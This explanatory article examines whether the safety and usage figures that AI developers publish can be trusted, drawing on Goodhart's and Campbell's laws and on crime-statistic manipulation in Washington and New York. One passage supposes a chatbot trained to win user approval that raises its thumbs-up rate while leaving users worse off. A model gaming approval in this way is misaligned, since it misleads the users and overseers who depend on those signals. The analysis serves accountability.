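# Can the safety and benefit figures that AI developers report about their own deployments be trusted?

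## What figures do AI developers publish about their own deployments?

AI developers publish figures about how their systems perform in real use. OpenAI estimates how many users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, show signs of a mental-health crisis. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counts the accounts it bans. Google has estimated how much electricity one request to its assistant, Gemini, uses. Most of these figures are self-reported, meaning that the company that sells the product also defines the figure, collects the data and decides whether to publish.

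Customers, investors and lawmakers depend on these figures because the conversations behind them are private and stored by the developer. Police forces, hospitals and other public agencies have reported on themselves for much longer, and outsiders have caught many of them skewing the results.

### Five kinds of figure

Some figures give the prevalence of harm, meaning the share of users, conversations or messages that show a given problem in a given period. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures describe the same behaviour, but the first is seven times larger because it is a share of users rather than messages.

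Enforcement counts record what the developer did about misuse. On its Transparency Hub web page, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. In January, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise. More abuse could explain it, as could better detection or a few spammers opening thousands of accounts each. Users won about 11% of their appeals in the later period, against 3% in the earlier one, so either the newer bans were less accurate or Anthropic reviewed them more generously.

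To produce safety test scores, a developer runs prepared prompts through a model, grades the answers and reports the share that pass, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Developers offer these scores as evidence of how the product will behave in deployment, although they come from tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 82% of answers to deliberately hard prompts passed on harassment. On a sample resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that only 0.056% of turns would break the same policy. Both figures depend on the prompts used, so quoting either without describing those prompts would be very misleading.

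Usage and productivity figures describe what people do with a product and how much time or money it saves them. Using OpenAI's data, Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help had fallen to 4.6% of requests. OpenAI's usage series covers only individual plans (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026), so it omits programmers whose employers pay for their accounts.

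AI developers also publish figures for the electricity or water a request uses, or the emissions it causes. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. The median is the value for the middle prompt when prompts are ranked by energy use, so it would stay the same if the longest prompts used ten times as much.

### From a conversation to a percentage

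Prevalence figures go through the most steps before publication. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two outside institutions, examined how often a conversation with Claude could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If a user writes that strangers are persecuting them and Claude emphatically agrees, the exchange goes through six steps before it counts towards that figure.

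| Step | What Sharma and colleagues did | What a developer could do instead | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Took 1.5 million consumer conversations | Choose other months, or business accounts | The sample's size and source |
| Classifier | Rated conversations with an automated tool | Flag more readily, or less | A description, and error rates if the developer gives them |
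| Category definition | Looked for a risk of distorted beliefs | Look only for proven harm | The wording |
| Numerator | Counted the severe cases | Add the moderate cases | The count at the chosen cut-off |
| Denominator | Divided by conversations | Divide by users, by messages, or by personal conversations only | The chosen denominator and any published breakdown |
| Publication | Released a paper | Delay it, release part of it, or keep it internal | Only what comes out |

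All the alternatives in the third column would be honest, but several would change the answer a great deal. For instance, the problem was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones, so including technical conversations in the denominator lowers the overall rate. The definition matters as much. Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for harm because they could seldom observe what users believed or did afterwards. Privacy rules also limited them to single transcripts, so a delusion that grows over many chats may never look severe in any one of them.

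The classifier has a less obvious effect. Two properties describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and specificity, the share of other conversations it correctly leaves out. The rate it produces is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity scans a million conversations, of which 1,000 truly belong in the category. It flags 900 of the true cases and 999 of the others, so the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true rate. With 99% specificity, it raises 9,990 false alarms and the measured rate is about eleven times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its own estimates that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases. Readers can calculate the true rate if a developer publishes both the classifier's sensitivity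 and its specificity. Without these figures, they cannot even tell whether the published rate is too high or too low.

Outsiders can get around some of this by testing the product themselves. Transluce, an independent research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models for *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026). But simulated users cannot be used to estimate how common real crises are. Transluce relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for anonymised information on how people really talk to the chatbots. It also needed the developers' help to study how the consumer apps differ from the programmers' interface that most evaluators test. The last row of the table is the hardest to check from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely allows a reader to judge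 whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Even when outsiders carry out assessments with inside access, developers can influence the timing, scope and publication.

### Why a rewarded measure loses accuracy

Discretion of this kind does little harm while nothing depends on the figure. Once a sale, a regulator's decision or a manager's bonus depends on it, an organisation can improve the figure either by improving the product or by changing how the figure is produced. The second is often quicker and cheaper, and it need not involve lying, because staff who settle hundreds of doubtful cases only have to settle a few more of them in the organisation's favour.

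Two "laws", often treated as one, describe the problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart arrived at his while working at the Bank of England. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that in 1970 he and a colleague found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy and incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this finding as one reason to lift its controls on lending in 1971, believing that interest rates alone could keep the money supply steady. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better interest, broad money grew far faster than the relationship predicted, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not preferred, kept behaving as before. Goodhart saw the same pattern in most developed countries, where the measure that the central bank had chosen almost always failed worst.

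Goodhart presented his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975, in a paper he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short text that a blog on central banking reposted, he writes that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, based on "some limited empirical observation". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a broader claim that comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Davies, in *Goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature without making temperature a bad measure. On this reading, which fits the monetary history well, the danger is in targeting a stand-in for what one cares about.

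The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached his law separately, as Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. He studied how governments evaluate social programmes and concluded that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples included police departments that superiors judged by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers left complaints unrecorded, which corrupted the rate. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed, and this corrupted justice. Campbell conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

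In Goodhart's case, the Bank could count the money correctly and still be misled, because the count no longer tracked what it had tracked before. In Campbell's, people tamper with the count or with the work it describes. AI developers could have either problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A developer that trained its model to win approval could therefore raise its approval rate while leaving users worse off, even if it counted every thumbs-up correctly, as in Goodhart's case. Campbell's problem would arise if the developer's staff narrowed the definition of a harmful conversation before a product launch.

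Campbell also noted that people trusted Chicago's census but not its election returns, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while little had yet depended on the census. For AI, this suggests considering what a developer stands to gain from a number before considering how carefully the developer describes its method.

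### Three ways of shaping a figure

An organisation that wants a better number, and does not want to invent one, has three main options.

Classification gaming means recording an event in a category that does not count towards the figure, or counts for less. For example, a developer could classify a borderline conversation about suicide as fiction. From outside, this can look like careful correction. GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on hate speech, and OpenAI explained in a note that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI left the low score in the table. But readers cannot check whether anyone reviewed the high scores with equal care, looking for answers that should have failed. This matters because an organisation that re-examines only its bad results will improve its figures even if every correction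 is right.

Definitional drift occurs when a figure keeps its name but what it counts, or how it is measured, changes. Under the heading "Child Safety Reporting", Anthropic (2025) gave 421 for the second half of 2024. Under the same heading, it later gave 5,005 for the second half of 2025 and 15,079 for the first half of 2026. The 36-fold rise from first to last is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two earlier numbers count pieces of content and the latest counts reports, each of which can cover several files. Detection changed too. Anthropic at first described only a search for known images, and later added classifiers that detect new ones. It stated the new unit openly, and nothing suggests that it chose the unit for effect. Drift often begins innocently, as methods improve. OpenAI warned that its future mental-health measurements may not be comparable with past ones, and the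 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing a later system card in *GPT-5.6* (2026), complained that many of the card's measurements no longer matched those in earlier cards. Drift becomes shaping when the organisation chooses a change for its effect on the number, or does not disclose the change.

Selective publication means releasing favourable figures and withholding or delaying unfavourable ones. It can mislead readers even when every published figure is correct. The paper by Sharma and colleagues counts in the developers' favour, because Anthropic's own researchers published a finding that was unfavourable to the product and showed an unfavourable trend. But one such paper doesn't show how many others developers have withheld.

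Honest error differs from all three because nobody chose it for its effect. For example, Anthropic gives a total of 15,079 reports, but the three categories listed beneath it add up to 14,825. The missing 254 may be a slip or an unlisted category, and it is hard to see who would gain from either. Over many figures, honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while errors from shaping lean towards the organisation's interest, so shaping is easier to detect in a long series than in one number. Outright fabrication, at the other extreme, means inventing events, deleting real ones, or publishing a percentage that no data produced. An auditor can expose a fabricated entry by comparing it with the underlying record. Shaping is harder to prove because the organisation can usually defend each individual entry or choice.

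### What it means to trust a figure

Trusting a figure can mean believing that its level is right, for example that the true rate is about one in a thousand, or believing only that its trend is right. The trend can be right even when the levels are wrong. Suppose the true rate halves, and the developer measures it both times with the classifier above, which has 99.9% specificity. The measured rate falls by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.145%. Both levels are wrong, but the direction is correct because the classifier's error rates stayed the same. If the developer had switched to a better classifier between the two measurements, it could have reported a fall even if nothing had changed for users.

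Sharma and colleagues report both a level and a trend, which readers can easily confuse. The level counts severe cases in the sample of 1.5 million conversations. The trend, an apparent rise between late 2024 and late 2025, counts moderate and severe cases together and comes from conversations on which users chose to send feedback. The researchers warn that a change in who sends feedback could explain the rise, so the trend is, so far, less well supported than the level.

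A third sense of trust is whether a figure supports the claims people base on it. Even if Anthropic counted its 11.4 million bans correctly, readers can't conclude from the count that Claude has become safer, or that more people are abusing it, unless Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it had, how many people were behind the banned ones and what changed in its detection.

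## How do agencies lower a count by reclassifying events?

When police game classifications, they usually record a crime as something less serious so that it drops out of the published total. The best-documented recent case is in Washington, D.C., where five inquiries examined the Metropolitan Police Department in 2025 and 2026. An older dispute about the same practice in New York is less settled.

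### Nine categories in Washington

Every day the department publishes totals for nine kinds of offence, including homicide, robbery, burglary, theft and assault with a dangerous weapon. The officer at the scene writes a report and chooses an offence. A sergeant or lieutenant checks the choice and approves the report, which is then used in the public totals. The department counts each incident once, under its most serious offence. The totals exclude dozens of other offences, although many of these are reported to the FBI, which keeps a separate count with its own definitions.

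To lower the total, an officer therefore has to record a different offence that roughly fits the facts and is not one of the nine. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) contains testimony about two such substitutes. Committee staff interviewed seven serving district commanders and one whom the department had suspended, and identified them only by letter to protect them from retaliation.

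"Commander A" described a shooting that hit nobody. The commander briefed a superior on it as an assault with a dangerous weapon, and word came back from an executive assistant chief: "You have an endangerment with a firearm." The commander asked whether this was a question or an instruction and was told it was an instruction, so the lesser offence went on the report. The D.C. Council had created that offence in recent years for people who fire a gun recklessly, and it is not one of the nine.

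After taking over a district, "Commander B" noticed that burglary calls were being recorded as unlawful entry plus theft. In the commander's example, a resident comes home to find the door open and the television gone from the wall. The commander conceded that the two labels were "technically" right, since someone had entered unlawfully and stolen something. But together they describe a burglary, and using them instead lowers the burglary total by one.

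The department's own investigators later found the same practice with thefts, on a larger scale. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one captain had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offence outside the nine. Axios reported in *Comer subpoenas D.C. police for crime data manipulation report* (2026) that commanders had also allegedly pressed officers to record thefts as "lost property", which is not a crime.

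The commanders gave the committee a consistent account of the motive for reclassifying crimes. Pamela Smith, police chief until the end of 2025, held crime briefings twice a week in person and three more times by video, and expected commanders to answer for crime in their districts. After a spree of about 13 robberies, one commander had to go first and explain to the room how they could have let it happen. "I did feel like I did the robberies", the commander told the committee. Asked whether a rise in the nine publicly reported offences bothered the chief more than a rise in others, the same commander said yes, because the department had to report those nine. The pressure therefore depended on a crime's category rather than its harm, and a commander could relieve it by reclassifying the crime as an offence outside the nine. Commanders also testified that Smith, unlike earlier chiefs, wanted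 senior officers to hear about any crime of these nine types before anyone classified it.

A changed classification isn't suspicious in itself, because witnesses sometimes take back their stories and camera footage sometimes contradicts the first account. Commander A, who complained about the shooting, told the committee that such changes were routine. The suspicious signs are that the changes mostly go in one direction, that a senior officer orders them before a detective has looked at the case, and that they are concentrated in the categories the public can see.

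### Five inquiries, each with an interest

In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of the department and sent in the National Guard, alleging that officials had falsified crime figures to make the city look safe. City leaders cited the same figures as evidence that crime was already falling. After that, almost everyone who investigated the figures wanted a particular answer.

Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published first. The US Attorney for the District, Jeanine Pirro, then announced her office's result, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges* (2025). Five days after the Republican staff published, the House Oversight Committee Democrats used the same interviews to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks*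 (2025). The police department finished its internal investigation in spring 2026, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General published *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) in July.

| Inquiry | Evidence | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Republican staff | Eight interviews with commanders | Pressure from the chief led to downgrading | Their party's president had justified the takeover with this claim; full transcripts withheld |
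| House Democratic staff | The same eight interviews | Nobody told commanders to manipulate data, and crime fell | They opposed the takeover and also chose their quotations |
| US Attorney | Nearly 6,000 police reports, more than 50 witnesses | A "significant number" of misclassified reports; no charges | She serves the president and credited him with the fall in crime |
| Police internal affairs | Interviews with dozens of officers, messages and edits to reports | 19 officers linked to misconduct, 13 facing possible dismissal | The department investigated itself and has not released the 554 pages |
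| Inspector general | 30 interviews, patrol ride-alongs, policies, 107 rejected reports | Controls broke down between 2015 and 2025 | Did not test whether past figures were accurate |

The two House reports conflict less than their titles suggest. Republican staff quoted Commander A saying that there was "always pressure" to use offences the public would not see. Democratic staff quoted the same commander saying that crime really was down from 2023: "I've lived that. I've experienced that." Both statements are probably true. The witnesses disagreed on other points. Commander F answered "no" when Republican staff asked about indirect pressure to use the newer, intermediate offences. Commander D thought that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would once have counted as unlawful discharge, a lesser offence, so the new category made the record more serious.

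Differences between districts could explain much of the disagreement among the eight commanders. The internal investigators found that the Second District recorded a disproportionate number of thefts as "taking property without right", followed by the Fifth, while the Seventh more often misclassified burglaries and armed assaults. All eight commanders could therefore have described their own districts honestly. Readers would need the transcripts to check which quotations were typical, but the committee's majority had not published them when the Democrats replied.

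The US Attorney's review had by far the most evidence but published the least informative result. It reported "a significant number" rather than a rate, so nobody can use it to correct the published totals. Fox News quoted Pirro's judgement that the conduct "does not rise to the level of a criminal charge". FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* described a draft of her office's findings. The draft blamed that culture mainly on the chief, but witnesses had also told the investigators that misclassification began years before she became chief.

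The Democrats found a bigger problem for the Republican account in a leaked copy of the draft. By their reading, the federal investigators had identified only six wrongly classified cases of endangerment with a firearm, and none of these should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. The Democrats also read the draft as identifying ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified that way. These numbers are small next to the 360 thefts from a single captain. These findings do not show that Commander A misremembered the shooting, and the internal investigators did allege that officers downgraded violent crimes too. But the most alarming substitution in the testimony may have been uncommon, and theft, which involves many low-stakes cases, looks like the bigger source of error.

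The internal investigation has the best evidence about individuals. A former district commander who had reclassified 157 offences told investigators that the changes made the records more accurate. The captain with the 360 thefts admitted labelling crimes improperly and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". An outsider counting edits couldn't tell the two cases apart. The captain's admission is stronger evidence than any of the commanders' general impressions because it exposed the captain to dismissal, although it also shifted some of the blame to superiors. A lieutenant said that everyone knew the Seventh District was "cooking the books".

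Smith did not speak to the internal investigators. She has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics, and she said in her farewell speech that she would never "compromise my integrity for a few crime numbers". NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* reports that the investigators did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Her denial and the captain's admission are compatible, because a chief who humiliates people over bad numbers will get better numbers without having to ask how they were produced. The disciplinary cases were still open in July 2026, when Newsday (2026) reported that 11 of the 13 officers remained on leave and two had left the force.

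### The unit that used to check

Until about 2013 the department had a Staff Review Unit, whose examiners checked that the listed offence in each incident report matched the officer's description and could send reports back for correction. When an officer, a sergeant and the unit disagreed about a classification, a coordinator in the unit made the final decision. The examiners worked outside the patrol chain of command, so no district commander could reward or punish them for their decisions.

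While changing its records system, the department closed the unit and never replaced it. District commanders and their supervisors became responsible for checking, and they were the same people who had to speak at the crime briefings. Two written orders continued to assign duties to the unit for more than a decade after it closed, which suggests that few people were reading them.

The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that the police department's current software let authorised users change the offence on a report after a supervisor had approved it. The system neither required a second approval nor notified the officer who had written the report. These changes had a legitimate use, mostly to correct entries for the FBI. The software logged who had changed what, but no unit was responsible for checking the log for signs of tampering. The division responsible for the department's risks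 had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations began.

In August 2025, a police supervisor who believed that three calls concerned a single event told a dispatcher to log them under one number. The calls were about three separate burglaries, close together, and the public total would have counted them as one if the dispatcher had not questioned the instruction. The department ended up recording all three. Staff told the inspectors that such cases were uncommon, and nothing suggests that this supervisor was trying to hide anything.

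The inspectors also looked at 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025. Supervisors rejected 66 of them for missing information, usually a blank or thin description of events, and gave no reason for 13. This is decent evidence of sloppy paperwork, which matters because a later checker cannot tell a burglary from a theft if the officer has not described the door. The rejected reports don't show how often officers downgraded crimes, because the evidence for that would be in the reports supervisors approved. The inspector general acknowledged this limit and left the accuracy of past figures to others. Several of the thirty volunteers described supervisors who influenced classifications to match the trend they wanted, but their accounts can't establish how often this happened either.

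The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and is setting up a new branch to audit reports, but it refused one element, a comparison of crime reports with emergency calls. The department replied that operators are not trained in the criminal code and that what a caller describes often turns out to be something else. That is true, but the comparison can still show where reclassification is unusually high. If 20% of burglary calls ordinarily end up recorded as something else, auditors should visit a district where the share jumps to 35%. The call log is valuable because people outside the police keep it, and no other part of the plan relied on such a record.

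### A wrong level and a false trend

None of the five inquiries produced a corrected crime total, so a hypothetical example helps show how downgrading would affect a total. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries in each of two years.

| Share downgraded | Recorded in year 1 | Recorded in year 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either year | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 8% in year 2 only | 1,000 | 920 | Down 8% |
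| 8% in both years | 920 | 920 | None |
| 8%, then 12% | 920 | 880 | Down about 4% |

In the second row the police chief can announce a fall of 8% that never happened. In the third row the level is wrong in both years but the trend is right. If *d* is the share that officers downgrade, then

recorded year 2 ÷ recorded year 1 = (true year 2 ÷ true year 1) × (1 − *d* in year 2) ÷ (1 − *d* in year 1).

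The last part of the formula equals one whenever the share of events downgraded stays the same, however large that share is. A department's published trend can therefore be accurate even if the department has long downgraded events, but not if it has only just started.

The formula also implies that the department can't sustain a false fall indefinitely. To show an 8% drop every year with no real improvement, it has to downgrade 8% of burglaries in the first year, about 15% in the second and about 34% by the fifth. Victims know what happened to them, so downgrading that many burglaries would be hard to hide.

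In Washington, *d* was not zero before Smith. The Washington Free Beacon's *A DC Police Sergeant Exposed Her Superiors for Misclassifying Crimes* draws on court records from a lawsuit that the city settled in 2025. In April 2018 the commander of the Fourth District asked a captain for a solution to the thefts that were "driving up the district's statistics". The solution was to record them as the offence of taking property without right, which the public report does not track. A lieutenant who helped devise the solution acknowledged that this was the reason for it. Use of the category grew by 500% after the instructions went out. The outlet is conservative and has an obvious interest in the story, but it relies on depositions and internal emails, which are better evidence than most of what the House reports quote.

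Some downgrading was therefore already in the baseline, which makes the trend slightly less distorted. But the draft from the US Attorney's office described a significant increase in pressure under Smith, and Commander A called the focus on statistics new. Most likely, *d* rose and the published figures overstated the fall in crime, by an amount that no inquiry has measured.

There is much less doubt that crime really fell. Homicides in the city fell 54%, from 274 in 2023 to 126 in 2025, and nobody has alleged that officers reclassified a homicide. All the commanders agreed that crime had come down. But the homicide figures are little help in estimating how much theft fell, because theft could have changed quite differently.

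Pirro went further in FOX 5 DC's *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'*, arguing that because crime had been higher than reported before the federal takeover, the president must have reduced it by more than the figures showed. This follows only if officers downgraded a smaller share of crimes after the takeover than before it. If the share stayed the same, crime fell by the percentage the department published. Pirro assumes the share fell, and she may be right, since commanders under investigation have good reason to be careful.

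When a department stops downgrading crimes, its recorded crime rises even if actual crime doesn't. If it had been downgrading 8% of 1,000 burglaries, its count would go from 920 to 1,000, an apparent rise of almost 9%. In Washington, police data for 2026 showed homicides down 36% on the year by mid-May and robberies down 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon up 37%. Some of that rise could come from officers now recording such assaults correctly, but probably not all of it. The department would have to have hidden about 27% of these assaults the year before, and the federal reviewers' ten misclassified cases don't suggest anything so large.

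The closest real case of known size is Los Angeles, where police admitted in 2015 that they had classified about 14,000 assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which lowered the city's crime rate by 7%, according to the Washington Free Beacon. An error of that size can make a small rise in crime look like a fall, but it cannot produce a fall of a half or more.

### The argument over New York

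Washington borrowed its style of crime briefing from New York, where the police introduced CompStat in 1994. Under CompStat, senior officers map recent crimes and question each precinct commander, in front of colleagues, about efforts to reduce them. In a 2011 survey of large police agencies, 79% of the 166 that replied were using it. New York's police reported that serious crime had fallen by almost 80% since 1990, but criminologists have long argued about how much of that fall is real.

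John Eterno, a criminologist at Molloy College, and Eli Silverman of John Jay College surveyed retired officers about crime reporting. *NYPD's Compstat* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010) found from managers' accounts that those who worked under CompStat felt much more pressure to reduce serious crime than those who worked before it, and that this pressure helped explain unethical reporting. For a larger study, *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014), the researchers emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks in March 2012, and 1,962 (48.2%) replied. They analysed the 1,770 who gave a usable retirement year of 1981 or later. Pressure from management and misuse of CompStat predicted whether an officer had encountered manipulated reports, while rank, race, sex and education did not.

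More than half of those who had retired since 2002 said they knew of manipulation, according to Fuller's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*, a commentary on the early results. Fuller adds that more than 80% knew of three or more instances, which must mean more than 80% of those who knew of any. Silverman thought the result showed a problem with the police department as a whole, contrary to its defence that only a few bad officers were involved.

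People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and the addresses came from a register that retirees join voluntarily. But self-selection cannot explain the whole result. If recent retirees replied at the same rate as everyone else, and nobody who ignored the email knew of a case, about a quarter of the recent retirees on the list would still have known of manipulation. Officers had also made secret recordings. On one, supervisors told whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come back to the station. An internal police investigation later confirmed the allegations of the officer who made that recording.

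Franklin Zimring, a criminologist at Berkeley, compared police figures for homicide, robbery, car theft and burglary with insurance claims, health statistics and surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime, none of which the police control. According to Fuller, the police figures matched the other records almost exactly. If officers had been hiding a growing share of burglaries, the police count should have fallen relative to the insurers' count.

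William Bratton, the police commissioner who had introduced CompStat, made a related argument in reply to the earlier survey. If manipulation had produced the fall in crime, he said, the easiest offence to manipulate should have fallen most. Officers can downgrade grand larceny by recording a lower value for the stolen goods, but it fell by only about 55% between 1993 and 2009. Car theft fell by about 90% and homicide by 76%, from 1,951 to 471. Those are the hardest offences to downgrade, because car owners need an accurate police report to claim on their insurance and bodies are hard to overlook.

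Bratton had his own record to defend, but the argument is a good one against the view that New York's fall in crime was an illusion. It is a much weaker defence of the larceny figure. If the police downgraded no grand larcenies in 1993 and one in ten by 2009, a true fall of 50% would appear as 55%, and no one could detect the difference from the car theft figures.

The survey measures the share of officers who know of manipulation, while Zimring's comparison concerns the share of crimes affected. A precinct can therefore be a "rotten barrel" and still report a nearly accurate count. Suppose supervisors in a precinct with 200 officers downgrade 20 of its 2,000 serious crimes in a year. The total is off by 1%, which no comparison with insurance data would detect. But if 30 officers learn of each case, the average officer knows of three.

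Zimring's test is also better evidence about the trend than the level. A police series that was always 8% too low would correlate perfectly with the insurers' series, as in the third row of the burglary table. The four offences he checked also did not include assault, for which Eterno and colleagues had their most worrying outside evidence. Visits to New York's emergency rooms for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, a 90% increase, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits for gun assaults rose from 224 to 514.

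These hospital figures probably missed many cases. They show only 224 gun-assault visits in a year, which looks far too few for a city that still had 471 homicides a decade later. Better recording by hospitals could therefore account for part of the increase. The gap is still too wide to dismiss, and officers have room to record a serious assault as a minor one.

Besides downgrading a crime, police can record the complaint as "unfounded", meaning they concluded it was false or baseless, so that it doesn't count as an offence at all. Laurel Eckhouse, a political scientist, looks for manipulation in the rapes that police record as unfounded. Rape cases suit this purpose because the decision often rests on whether a detective believes the complainant, which leaves a lot of room for discretion. If the unfounded share rises once a department starts judging its commanders by numbers, while people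 report as many rapes as before, it is natural to suspect manipulation. Researchers can use this measure without a whistleblower or access to individual files, but it can't distinguish a detective who is protecting the figures from one who simply disbelieves more victims.

The surest way to settle the New York dispute would have been to reclassify a random sample of crime reports using the officers' descriptions. The head of the city's anti-corruption commission asked to see the reports in 2005, but the police refused, the mayor declined to overrule them, and the commission head resigned. Former federal prosecutors gained access to the department for a 2013 review, but they examined its audit system, not the crime reports themselves. On the evidence outsiders have, most of New York's fall in crime was real, downgrading was common knowledge among officers, and the figures for homicide and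 car theft deserve more trust than those for larceny and assault. Medical examiners and insurers, who have no stake in the police total, keep their own records of homicides and car thefts, whereas a private conversation with a chatbot usually has no such second record.

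## How do definitions change a figure without a false entry?

Checking a figure against a second record is less useful if the two were compiled under different counting rules. Washington, for example, has two official homicide totals for 2025, the police department's 126 and the FBI's 116. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General considers both correct because each agency followed its own method.

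### Two correct totals for one city

| Rule | D.C. police | FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of each offence | D.C. criminal code | The FBI's own definitions |
| Offences in the published data | Nine | Dozens more |
| Unit counted | Incidents | Victims |
| Several offences in one incident | The most serious only | All of them, up to ten |
| Whose reports | The police department's | Every agency that reports, such as the transit police |
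| Date used | When someone filed the report | When the crime happened |

Some of these rules can't explain the ten missing homicides. Both systems publish homicides, and a rule that keeps only the most serious offence never drops one, because no offence is more serious. Counting victims and adding other agencies' cases can only raise the FBI's total, which is the lower of the two. That leaves dates and definitions, unless some reports never reached the FBI. For example, if someone was shot in December 2024 and the police filed the homicide report in January, the two systems would put the death in different years. The inspector general doesn't explain the ten-case difference.

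Definitions matter more for assault. An attack with pepper spray may be a "simple assault" under the D.C. code, which keeps it out of the nine published offences. The FBI requires police to report the same attack as an aggravated assault. A city that switched from one rule to the other would change its assault figure without changing any police reports.

This case looks innocent because the FBI wrote its rules for the whole country and the department's own homicide count is the less flattering of the two. Both totals can be reached without a false entry, whereas the officers who downgraded thefts in Washington had to record the wrong offence. In the cases that follow, the agency chose or kept a rule that helped its argument.

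### When the clock starts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, had guidelines calling for an appointment within 14 days of the veteran's "desired date", according to HeraldNet's *Watchdog*. Measuring from that date is reasonable, since someone who asks in March for a check-up in June hasn't waited three months. But the desired date is whatever the scheduler enters. Suppose a veteran phones on 1 March hoping to see a doctor soon, and the first opening is on 10 June. The wait is 101 days from the call, but it is recorded as zero if the veteran accepts 10 June and the scheduler enters that as the desired date.

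In 2014 the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) checked 226 first primary care appointments in Phoenix. Phoenix had reported that these veterans waited 24 days on average and that 43% waited more than 14 days, but the inspectors found an average of 115 days, with about 84% waiting more than 14 (VA OIG, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths*, interim findings, 2014, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly). In its final report, VA OIG (2014) said it measured waits from the earliest sign that a patient wanted care. About a quarter of the veterans had received some care while they waited, for instance in an emergency room.

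The definition doesn't account for the whole 91-day gap. Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014) reported that superiors had pressed schedulers to alter waiting times, which counted towards bonuses and pay rises. In Tucson, an anonymous employee alleged that a nurse manager had explained how to misstate the desired date to meet the 14-day goal. VA OIG (2016) investigated the complaint by interviewing the employee and 23 other staff. Entering a date the patient never mentioned is a false entry, but entering the date the patient settled for after hearing that there was nothing sooner is arguably within the rule. The Phoenix averages can't separate the two. The main weakness of the desired date as a starting point is that the entry itself is the only record of what the patient wanted.

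English hospitals had a similar choice in how to measure long emergency waits. For years the National Health Service (NHS) published the number of patients who waited over 12 hours from the "decision to admit", when a doctor decides that a patient needs a ward bed. A patient who arrives at 8 am, gets that decision at 6 pm and reaches the ward at 5 am the next day has spent 21 hours in the department. The official wait is 11 hours, so the patient isn't counted.

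The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body for emergency doctors, campaigned against this measure. RCEM (2023) compared the published count for 2020/21 with hospital statistics measured from arrival, and a later briefing, RCEM (2023), did the same for 2022. NHS England's *Hospital Accident & Emergency Activity, 2024-25* gives both figures for 2024/25.

| Period | Over 12 hours from decision to admit | Over 12 hours from arrival | Ratio |
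|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 14,150 | 302,784 | 21 |
| 2022 | 347,703 | 1,656,206 | 4.8 |
| 2024/25 | 532,451 | 1,880,272 | 3.5 |

The later clock explains only part of the gap. The count from arrival also includes patients who eventually go home, while the other count covers only those who need a bed. Still, someone who read only the first column in 2020/21 would have thought waits of this length were rare.

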